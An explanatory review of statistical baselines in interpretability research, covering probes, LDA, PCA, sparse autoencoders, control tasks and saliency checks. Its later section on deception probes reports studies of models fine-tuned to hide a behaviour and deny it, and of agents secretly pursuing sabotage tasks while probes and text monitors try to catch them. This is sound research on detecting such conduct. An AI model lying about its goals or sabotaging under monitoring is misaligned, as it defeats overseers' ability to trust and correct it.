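# Simple statistical baselines and the claims of AI interpretability research

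## Which classical methods serve as baselines, and what do they compute?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks, most often language models. Researchers build methods to read what a network represents about a text, draw out knowledge it leaves unstated in its answers, change its behaviour by intervening on its internals, and detect when it behaves unusually. To judge such a method, they need to compare its score with that of a baseline, which is a simpler or deliberately uninformed method run on the same task.

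*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that answers yes-or-no questions from a model's internal state by searching for a direction that satisfies rules of logical consistency. Its average accuracy across five models was 71.2%. Principal component analysis, a technique from 1901, reached 70.1% on the same internal states.

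Comparisons like this one recur across the field, and they mostly use the same few textbook methods as baselines: difference in means, logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, principal component analysis, k-means and the Mahalanobis distance. Each can be written in a line or two of algebra, and that algebra explains much of their success and failure on neural networks.

### Activations, probes and steering

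A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds one vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Most of the work below assumes that a concept such as "this text is positive in tone" corresponds to a direction in that space (or a small set of directions), and that an activation further along the direction carries more of the concept. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis.

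A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from activations. A linear probe consists of a direction w. It gives an activation x the score

wᵀx

which is the sum of the products of their entries, and it answers "yes" when the score passes some threshold. Accuracy depends on where the threshold sits. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not: it is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The measure suits methods that supply a direction and no cut-off.

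Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. In the simplest form, researchers pick a direction w and a strength α and replace each activation h with

h + αw

The same vector can thus serve as both a probe and a steering vector, though the best vector for one use may not be the best for the other. The second worked example below is relevant to this question.

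### Sparse autoencoders

Of the elaborate methods, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is most often compared with classical baselines. It is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, each as its own direction, with only a few active on any given input. If that is right, a single coordinate of an activation means little, and researchers need a way to recover the features from a vector with far fewer coordinates than there are features.

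Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer vector z that consists mostly of zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and f is a function that sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average:

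‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes active entries of z by adding up their sizes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Several newer variants drop the penalty and directly limit how many entries may be active. Each entry of z is called a latent. The matching column of D is the latent's direction, and the matching row of E, with its constant, determines when the latent is active.

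For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the activation, on 500 million tokens. Each SAE took about 12 hours of processor time. A common score for an SAE is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. It is 0 for a method that always outputs the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Training needs no concept labels, but the resulting latents have no names, so researchers usually have another language model describe each one from the texts that activate it.

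### Methods that need labels

Suppose a researcher has activations from texts that have some property and from texts that lack it. Write μ₁ for the average of the positive examples and μ₀ for the average of the negative ones. The difference in means is

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The method requires no optimisation and has no settings to choose. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding and steering concepts, takes the vector's dot product with an activation to detect a concept and adds a multiple of the vector to the activation to steer. The formula does not account for how the points scatter around their averages.

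Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) puts the scatter in. It uses the within-class covariance Σ, a square table of numbers. The diagonal entries give the variance of each coordinate around its class average, and the others record how far each two coordinates vary together. The direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which each class spreads widely and more weight to those in which it is compact. The resulting direction has the largest possible ratio of between-class to within-class variance in its scores. When Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the classes spread equally in every direction, the inverse only rescales the vector, and LDA reduces to the difference in means. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) similarly describe the general case as a difference in means taken after stretching and squeezing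 the space until its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

If both classes follow normal distributions with the same Σ, LDA is optimal, and no other score, linear or otherwise, reaches a higher AUROC. One number then fixes its performance: the separation D between the class averages, where

D² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

With classes of equal size, LDA's accuracy is Φ(D/2) and its AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t.

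The trouble is estimating Σ. For 2,304 dimensions it has about 2.7 million distinct entries, and when there are fewer examples than dimensions it has no inverse at all. The usual repair adds a constant γ to the diagonal:

w = (Σ + γI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) treats γ in this formula as adjustable. As γ grows, the direction approaches the difference in means, and as γ shrinks, the correction for covariance dominates. So a researcher who reports "LDA" on a real network has nearly always used a direction between the difference in means and the fully corrected one.

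Logistic regression takes another route to a direction. It models the probability that x is a positive example as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀx + b)))

and searches for the w and b that make the average of −[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] as small as possible, where y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The expression is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Logistic regression does not assume normal distributions and never estimates Σ. For normal classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, however, it arrives at LDA's direction, as Marks and Tegmark prove.

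With limited data, the two differ. A few hundred points in thousands of dimensions can usually be separated without error, and logistic regression then moves toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the nearest points of the two classes, so a few borderline examples determine the result. A penalty on the size of w, which most implementations include, limits this effect.

### Methods that need few labels or none

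Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Let x̄ be the average of all the points. PCA computes the covariance of the whole set,

S = average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ

and returns the eigenvectors of S in order of their eigenvalues. The top eigenvector is the unit vector v with the largest vᵀSv, the variance of the points along v. No label enters the calculation.

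The result of PCA depends on which points it is applied to, and papers that report a "PCA baseline" differ on this. Wu and colleagues use only the positive examples and subtract their average first. The steering toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) includes a version that uses the differences between paired examples. Whichever points are used, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because if v is a principal component, so is −v. PCA can therefore find an axis that runs between true and false without indicating which end is true. *EasySteer* chooses the sign by checking which class projects further along v, which requires labels. Burns and colleagues scored their own unsupervised method under both possible labellings and kept the better one. In both cases the labels supply a single bit, far less than a trained probe gets from them. Burns and colleagues therefore treat logistic regression with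 full labels, which reached 83.7% in the comparison that opened this section, as a ceiling.

The k-means algorithm splits points into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Each step lowers the total squared distance between the points and their centres. The algorithm can stop at a suboptimal solution, so people run it from several sets of starting centres. It doesn't label the groups it finds, just as an SAE doesn't label its latents.

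PCA, k-means and the SAE look unrelated, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that they solve one problem under different restrictions. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix A and look for a set of directions V and a table of amounts U that make

‖A − UVᵀ‖²

small. In k-means, each activation may use exactly one direction, at full strength. PCA lets each activation use all of them in any amount but requires the directions to be perpendicular. An SAE allows each activation a few directions from a long list and has a network compute the amounts.

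Of these, PCA gives the smallest error for a given number of directions, but it can miss features that every example shares. In an example from Fel and colleagues, if every picture in a collection of dogs shows a head, the head contributes no variance, and PCA will not list it. PCA's directions can also be unstable. When Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the same images, on three image classifiers, PCA's instability score was 0.38 to 0.43, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for k-means.

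Catching unusual behaviour calls for a different sort of quantity, since there may be no examples of the behaviour to learn from. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an activation x from an average μ is

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation x lies from the mean μ, in units of the data's spread in each direction, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. A researcher estimates μ and Σ from activations known to be normal and flags new ones whose distance is large, so the method needs no labelled anomalies. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes among its detectors a variant for classifiers, which does need class labels. This variant computes one mean per class with a shared Σ and uses the distance to the nearest mean.

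The Mahalanobis distance is best justified when activations follow a normal distribution, and the class version also assumes that every class has the same covariance. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces part of the method's uneven performance to violations of these assumptions, especially to activation vectors whose lengths vary in ways the normal model does not predict. Its remedy is to scale every vector to length 1 before any other computation, so two baselines called "Mahalanobis" may differ in whether they include this step.

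### A first example: PCA fails, then succeeds

In a toy example, a network's activations have two coordinates. Activations for true statements scatter around (1, 0) and those for false statements around (−1, 0), with equal numbers of each. Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variance 0.25 in the first and 9 in the second. The second coordinate could represent the statement's subject matter, which varies widely and is unrelated to truth.

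LDA computes Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = (8, 0), which points along the first axis. With the threshold at zero, it misclassifies a point only when the point lies more than two standard deviations from its class mean toward the other class, so its accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. The difference in means, (2, 0), points in the same direction and gives the same accuracy.

PCA finds the direction of greatest variance across both classes combined. The variance is 1.25 along the first axis, which separates true from false statements (0.25 from the scatter within each class and 1 from the gap between them), and 9 along the second, which tracks subject matter. The top component is therefore the second axis. Both classes have the same distribution along it, so the resulting classifier is right half the time. K-means with k = 2 also fails. Splitting the data along the subject-matter axis lowers the average squared distance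 to the cluster centers by about 5.7, while splitting it between true and false lowers it by about 1.0, so the algorithm groups statements by subject.

PCA can find the first axis without labels if the points come in contrast pairs. A contrast pair is the same question completed with two opposite answers, such as "Yes" and "No", so that one completion is true and the other false. We assume that the two completions have exactly the same second coordinate, because they are about the same subject, and that their scatter on the first is still independent. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation then cancels the second coordinate and leaves a first coordinate near 2 when "Yes" is the true answer and near −2 when "No" is. All the remaining variance, 4.5, lies on the first axis, so PCA finds that axis. Once someone specifies which sign means "Yes", the sign of the difference gives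 the right answer for 99.8% of questions. This is higher than LDA's 97.7% because each question now provides two noisy readings instead of one.

The two partners' second coordinates must be strongly correlated, though they need not be identical. If their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 18(1 − ρ), which is below 4.5 only when ρ is above 0.75. At lower correlations, PCA returns to the subject-matter axis. Any other difference within pairs can also obscure truth if its size varies from question to question. A difference that is constant across pairs is easier to remove. For example, every "Yes" completion ends in "Yes", and Burns and colleagues remove the effect by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and doing the same for "No".

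Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Whether those directions track truth depends on the model and the dataset. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from the LLaMA-2 models along their top two principal components, using datasets designed to vary little in anything except truth. For statements of the form "x is larger than y", for example, they kept the numbers between 51 and 99, because with a wider range the sizes of the numbers dominated the top components. True and false statements separated clearly in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but in the 7-billion-parameter model, statements about numbers clustered by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty".

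### A second example: the difference in means loses to LDA

Suppose the class averages are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), so their difference is (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and this time their correlation is 0.9.

The difference in means uses only the first coordinate, where the class averages lie one standard deviation apart, so its accuracy is Φ(0.5), about 69%. LDA's direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). The second coordinate has the same average in both classes and would be useless as a probe by itself, but its noise is strongly correlated with the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first removes 81% of the noise variance without changing the gap between the class averages. This raises the separation D from 1 to 2.29, the accuracy to about 87%, and the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95.

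| Method | Labels | Accuracy, first example | Accuracy, second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | yes | 97.7% | 69% |
| LDA | yes | 97.7% | 87% |
| Logistic regression, unlimited data | yes | 97.7% | 87% |
| PCA, top component | only for the sign | 50% | 61% |
| k-means, k = 2 | only to name the groups | 50% | 61% |
| PCA on differences of contrast pairs | only for the sign | 99.8% | 95% |

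The last row counts correct answers per pair, assuming in both examples that partners have exactly the same second coordinate. In the second example, subtraction helps for the same reason LDA does, by removing noise correlated with the second coordinate. LDA has to estimate that noise from data, whereas subtracting one member of a well-made pair from the other cancels it without any estimation.

Setting γ to 1, the average variance per coordinate, turns the direction to (1, −0.45) and lowers LDA's accuracy from 87% to about 79%. This regularisation is unnecessary with two coordinates and plenty of data. With thousands of coordinates and few examples, the estimate of Σ is so noisy that some regularisation is unavoidable, and the best γ has to be found by experiment. Sadeghi and Becker did this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters. Detection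 was best when γ was near the average within-class variance, with AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The correlations that separate the two methods in the toy case evidently exist in real activations, so a paper that beats only the difference in means at detection may have left a stronger linear baseline untried.

The directions these methods find range from nearly identical to almost unrelated. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with the difference in means by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty in Qwen, where the two classes overlap more, it was 0.80. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines activations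 from just before a model obeys either its system prompt or a conflicting user. There, the average absolute cosine was 0.07 between the difference in means and logistic regression, and 0.02 between the difference in means and LDA. All of these directions still separated the two outcomes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many different directions can separate the same points, so a high score for one direction is weak evidence that the network uses it.

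That matters for steering. In the second toy example, the classes differ only by (1, 0). Suppose a researcher pushes an average negative example along LDA's direction until its LDA score equals that of an average positive one. The push is (0.55, −0.50), which covers about half the real gap and also shifts the second coordinate, where the classes do not differ. Although LDA's vector is good for reading the concept, it poorly describes what changes when the concept changes.

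Sadeghi and Becker found the same split in their three models. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The direction that steered most strongly was always closer to the difference in means than the direction that probed best. For truthfulness, the direction with γ set to the average variance moved the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means. They attribute this largely to estimating the directions on texts unlike the prompts they steered.

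Marks and Tegmark had earlier got a starker result when they added truth directions to the activations of false statements. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, a logistic regression direction trained on statements about cities moved the model 13% of the way to treating false translations as true, and the difference in means moved it 77% of the way. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 55% for logistic regression and 58% for the difference in means.

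## What does it show when a simpler or random method scores the same?

### Three claims and four kinds of baseline

A paper that introduces an interpretability method can make three separate claims. The first is that the method is useful, meaning that it beats existing methods. The second is that it works because of the structure its designers built into it. The third is that it has found something real in the network.

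A matching score from a simpler method can cast doubt on the explanation for a result without casting doubt on the result itself. Burns and colleagues built their method on rules of logical consistency, but PCA scored within about a point of it without using those rules. That counts against the idea that the rules explain the method's success, but not against the finding that activations separate right answers from wrong ones, because PCA found the same thing.

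Papers often don't make clear what they are claiming. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. They criticize methods presented as helping people, and exempt work on model internals aimed mainly at scientific understanding. But researchers often present the same method as serving both purposes.

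*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove them wrong. Baselines are an easy source of such tests. There are four main kinds, and the null baseline has two rows in the table below because its meaning depends on what the researcher randomises.

| Baseline | What the researcher runs | Claim it tests | What a tie suggests |
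|---|---|---|---|
| Simple competitor | A standard method on the same data | Usefulness | People could use the standard method instead |
| Null, random method | The new method with its key part set at random | Explanation | The score doesn't come from what that part learned |
| Null, random network | The new method on an untrained network | Finding | The score doesn't depend on what the network learned |
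| Input-only | A method that reads the text but no activations | Finding | The text alone was enough |
| Ablation | The new method with one part removed | Explanation | That part contributed little |

Korznikov and colleagues test sparse autoencoders against a null baseline, in which parts of the autoencoder are frozen at random values. Statistical tests of equivalence can help determine whether a small gap counts as a tie.

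### What a tie does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a score on a claim:

odds after = odds before × P(score | claim true) / P(score | claim false)

Suppose a researcher starts at even odds that a method's explanation is right, and thinks a high score has probability 0.9 if the explanation is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. Seeing a high score multiplies the odds by 9, so the researcher now gives the explanation a 90% chance of being right.

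The 0.1 was a guess, however. If the method also tends to score high with its key part randomised, the true figure may be nearer 0.7, which means a wrong explanation would produce a high score nearly as often as a right one. The factor is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and the same person ends up 56% confident in the explanation, even though the paper's score hasn't changed.

A tie can also be direct evidence against an explanation. If the key part matters, randomising it should usually lower the score, so a tie might have probability 0.1 if the explanation is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. A tie would then divide the odds that the explanation is right by 7, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 13%. (This calculation replaces the previous one, because applying both would count the same data twice.) The finding can still hold despite the tie. If both versions read activations from a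 trained network and score well, both support the claim that the activations contain the information.

A tie on an easy task is also very weak evidence against an explanation. When almost any method scores 97%, a tie is likely even if the explanation is right. The early work on random baselines had this problem.

### Random encoders

In 2018, many language networks were LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time. Researchers trained probes to predict grammatical properties from the networks' activations, and took high accuracy as a sign that the networks had learned grammar.

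Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, included an untrained LSTM with random weights. Their classifiers labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech, or with one of 1,327 "supertags", which describe its role in the sentence in finer detail. The full labelled dataset had about 50,000 sentences. The trained network in the comparison below is a language model that had seen 63 million sentences. The accuracies are percentages for the first LSTM layer.

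| | Parts of speech, all labels | Parts of speech, 1% of labels | Supertags, all labels | Supertags, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 96.7 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| Untrained network (first of two) | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Most common tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

With all the labels, training the network seems to add only 3 points on part-of-speech tagging. With only 1% of the labels, training adds 20 points, and the untrained network does worse than a lookup table of each word's most common tag.

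Zhang and Bowman suspected that a classifier trained on plenty of labels could work out the neighbouring words from an activation and memorise which tags go with which combinations. When they trained classifiers to identify the neighbouring words, the classifiers did better with activations from the untrained networks than with those from any trained one. So the trained networks' advantage at tagging did not come from preserving the words more faithfully. The claim that they had learned some grammar was therefore better supported than the first comparison suggested.

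Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, ran a similar test on sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector. The trained encoders they compared against included InferSent, which needed a large set of labelled sentence pairs, and SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. Their own encoders combined ready-made word vectors using random weights, and they trained only a logistic regression classifier on top.

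On ten standard tasks, such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases, InferSent scored an average of 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder, and SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower. The SkipThought comparison isn't quite fair, because SkipThought used older word vectors.

The word vectors were still trained, and only the encoder was random. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the word vectors rather than the encoders. The result doesn't show that training an encoder is pointless, because on a test of whether someone had swapped two adjacent words, the trained encoder SkipThought scored 69.4% and the best random encoder 62.9%. Scores on the ten standard tasks mostly didn't depend on that kind of knowledge. Wieting and Kiela quote two machine learning researchers, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, who said that when random features work, one can conclude either that the features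 are powerful or that "that problem was trivial".

They also found that a common baseline had been too weak. Researchers often compared encoders that output 4,096 numbers with a simple combination of word vectors that had only 300 numbers. Randomly projecting the word vectors to 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy at classifying questions from 81.5% to 88.8%, slightly above SkipThought's 88.4%. Part of the encoders' apparent advantage came from giving the final classifier more numbers.

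### Control tasks

A null baseline can also keep the trained network and randomise the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be an adverb. No network could have learned these tags from ordinary text, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

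They used activations from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and compared a linear probe with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The control accuracies in the last two rows follow from their reported accuracy and selectivity.

| Probe and activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
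| Neural network, ELMo first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The two probes on the first layer score almost the same on real tags, but the neural network can memorise almost any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably raise selectivity.

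The last two rows are also nearly tied on accuracy, with ELMo's second layer 0.3 points above an untrained LSTM. But the second layer's lower score on random tags shows that word identity is harder to read from it. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must be relying on something else in that layer, which ELMo acquired in training. If they are right, the near-tie doesn't mean that the layer holds nothing about parts of speech beyond the identity of the words.

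Later work disputed the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task. This makes the control task unnaturally simple, and the best possible model for it is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave a misleading ranking. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model itself, reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It was therefore the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

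*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Arbitrary labels, which a probe can only memorise, take many bits to send, so the measure reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut that concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes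 in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

A control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed around. A probe for honesty could pass one and still be detecting, say, a nervous tone that usually accompanies lies. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is therefore too generous in treating high selectivity as an indication that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

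### Saliency maps that survived without the network

A saliency map is a heat map meant to mark the image pixels that mattered most to a network's decision. Researchers had often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all.

Their first test replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until no trained weights were left. A map that explains what the network learned should change drastically as this happens. Maps made from plain gradients (how much the output changes when a pixel changes) did, as did maps from a method called Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map throughout.

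Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, fell in between. In its map for a picture of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed values, which separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, dropped to zero almost at once, a change that anyone judging by eye would have missed.

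For their second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that involves no training and no network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides one small filter across the image. There, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. That pattern of active units stays the same across a uniform patch of the image and changes at an edge, so the architecture produces edges in the map whatever the weights are.

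This refutes the claim that such a map shows what the network learned, at least for the images tested. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, because they picked out the deciding object in the trained network but not in a random one. When a photograph has one main object, the comparison is uninformative because an outline of that object looks right for almost any network. With several objects, a method that only finds edges should produce a different map from one that tracks the decision.

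### When the text alone is enough

Input-only baselines have a precedent in tests of language understanding. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Lee and colleagues recount that models could often answer correctly on popular datasets after seeing only one of the sentences. The datasets contained accidental clues, so a high score was weak evidence that a model had compared the two sentences.

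*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to methods that describe activations in words. These methods pass activations from a target model into a second language model, the verbaliser, and ask it a question about them. If the target's input is "United States", the question might be what currency the country uses. One method, Patchscopes, needs no extra training, while another, LIT, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. The input-only baseline gave a model the original text and the question.

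| Average accuracy on six kinds of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Since the text was enough to answer these questions, the scores can't show that the verbaliser learned anything else about the target. To investigate what it might be doing, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. This method also averaged 0.64. The activations therefore preserve the text well enough for a verbaliser to recover it and answer from its own general knowledge.

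Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by inventing people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies, and training only the target on their biographies. Both methods then scored zero on every attribute. When the researchers also trained the verbaliser on these biographies, Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and LIT 0.24.

The verbaliser was evidently answering from its own training. When the researchers replaced the target with one that had never seen the biographies, and so had no information about these people to report, the averages were 0.37 and 0.27, no lower than before. This counts against another possible explanation of the earlier result, that a verbaliser needs the right vocabulary before it can read the target.

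These results undermine the claim that the two methods' outputs reflect the target's knowledge, at least for models of this size and mostly for factual questions. The activations probably did contain some of that knowledge, because logistic regression on the activations of the target that had seen the biographies averaged 0.25 on people held out from the probe's training, with at most ten possible answers per attribute.

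### Deception probes against text monitors

Deception probes are meant to detect, from a model's activations, when it is deliberately saying something false. A natural alternative is to have another language model read the transcript and look for lies. *Caught in the Act* (2025), for example, benchmarks its probes against GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to compare performance and weigh it against cost.

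*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors help an audit, even if they only pick up something that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that they justify confident claims about what a model believes, which makes it a claim about the network rather than about usefulness.

Their results were discouraging for the strong hope. When they told models to lie, probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. They then fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. The same detectors scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, while a language model reading the written reasoning scored 0.82. But an input-only baseline can be unfairly strong as well as unfairly weak. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this test favoured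 a method that reads the reasoning, because they had used that reasoning to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs.

Probes did better in a later study with far more training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 152,980 transcripts labelled for whether they contained a knowing falsehood. They tested the probes on AI agents told to pursue a hidden task alongside their official one, using two sets of scenarios, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% and the best text monitor 97.7%. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

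The two scores are close, but AUROC averages over every threshold, and someone monitoring an agent cares most about thresholds with few false alarms. At a 1% false alarm rate, one of the probes on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor built on the model Kimi K3. The text monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether probes beat a monitor that reads both.

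Even an exact tie could favour the probe, because it needs less compute. It performs a small calculation on activations the model produces anyway, whereas a text monitor has to run another large model over the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the monitors as needing orders of magnitude more compute. If the claim is that probes are useful, this is a good reply to the objection that the text carries the same signal, but it doesn't support the claim that activations reveal something the text doesn't. The compute argument also needs its own baseline, such as a bag-of-words model, a text classifier that only counts words and so needs little compute.

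To test the claim about activations, Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that denied having a particular hidden goal, though one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so no text monitor could distinguish the lies from the true denials. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

This rules out the text as the source of the signal, but a simpler method scored about the same without a probe. The method is to ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". Across eight models with hidden goals, this self-report had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

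The finding still holds despite the tie, since both methods show that the model carries information about whether its denial is true. But the tie means there is no longer a reason to credit the probe's design or large training set for uncovering that information. The probe doesn't have an advantage in compute either, because it also read activations from a follow-up question. In the sabotage scenarios, the best probe caught more cases than self-report at the same false alarm rate, so the case for its usefulness is stronger there.

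## Did searching for a model's knowledge beat principal components?

Deception probes learn from examples that someone has labelled as lies. For questions that people can't answer reliably, such labels are missing or wrong. Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method based on logical consistency, for that situation. PCA came within about a point of matching it.

### Why look for knowledge without labels?

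A language model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to earn high ratings may learn to write whatever raters find convincing. Burns and colleagues attribute both problems to the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so they don't expect larger models alone to solve them.

A supervised probe has a related weakness, because its labels come from people. If the labellers share a false belief, a probe that predicts what people think will score higher than one that predicts what is true. Burns and colleagues therefore looked for a property that truth must have and that few other features in a model would share. They chose negation, since a clear yes-or-no question has exactly one correct answer.

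### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from contrast pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the activation at the last token of each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second. The results are x̃⁺ and x̃⁻.

A probe then converts each activation into a probability that the text is true, using the same formula as logistic regression, with a direction θ and a constant b. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Since there are no labels to fit, CCS adjusts θ and b to minimise the average over all pairs of

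[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

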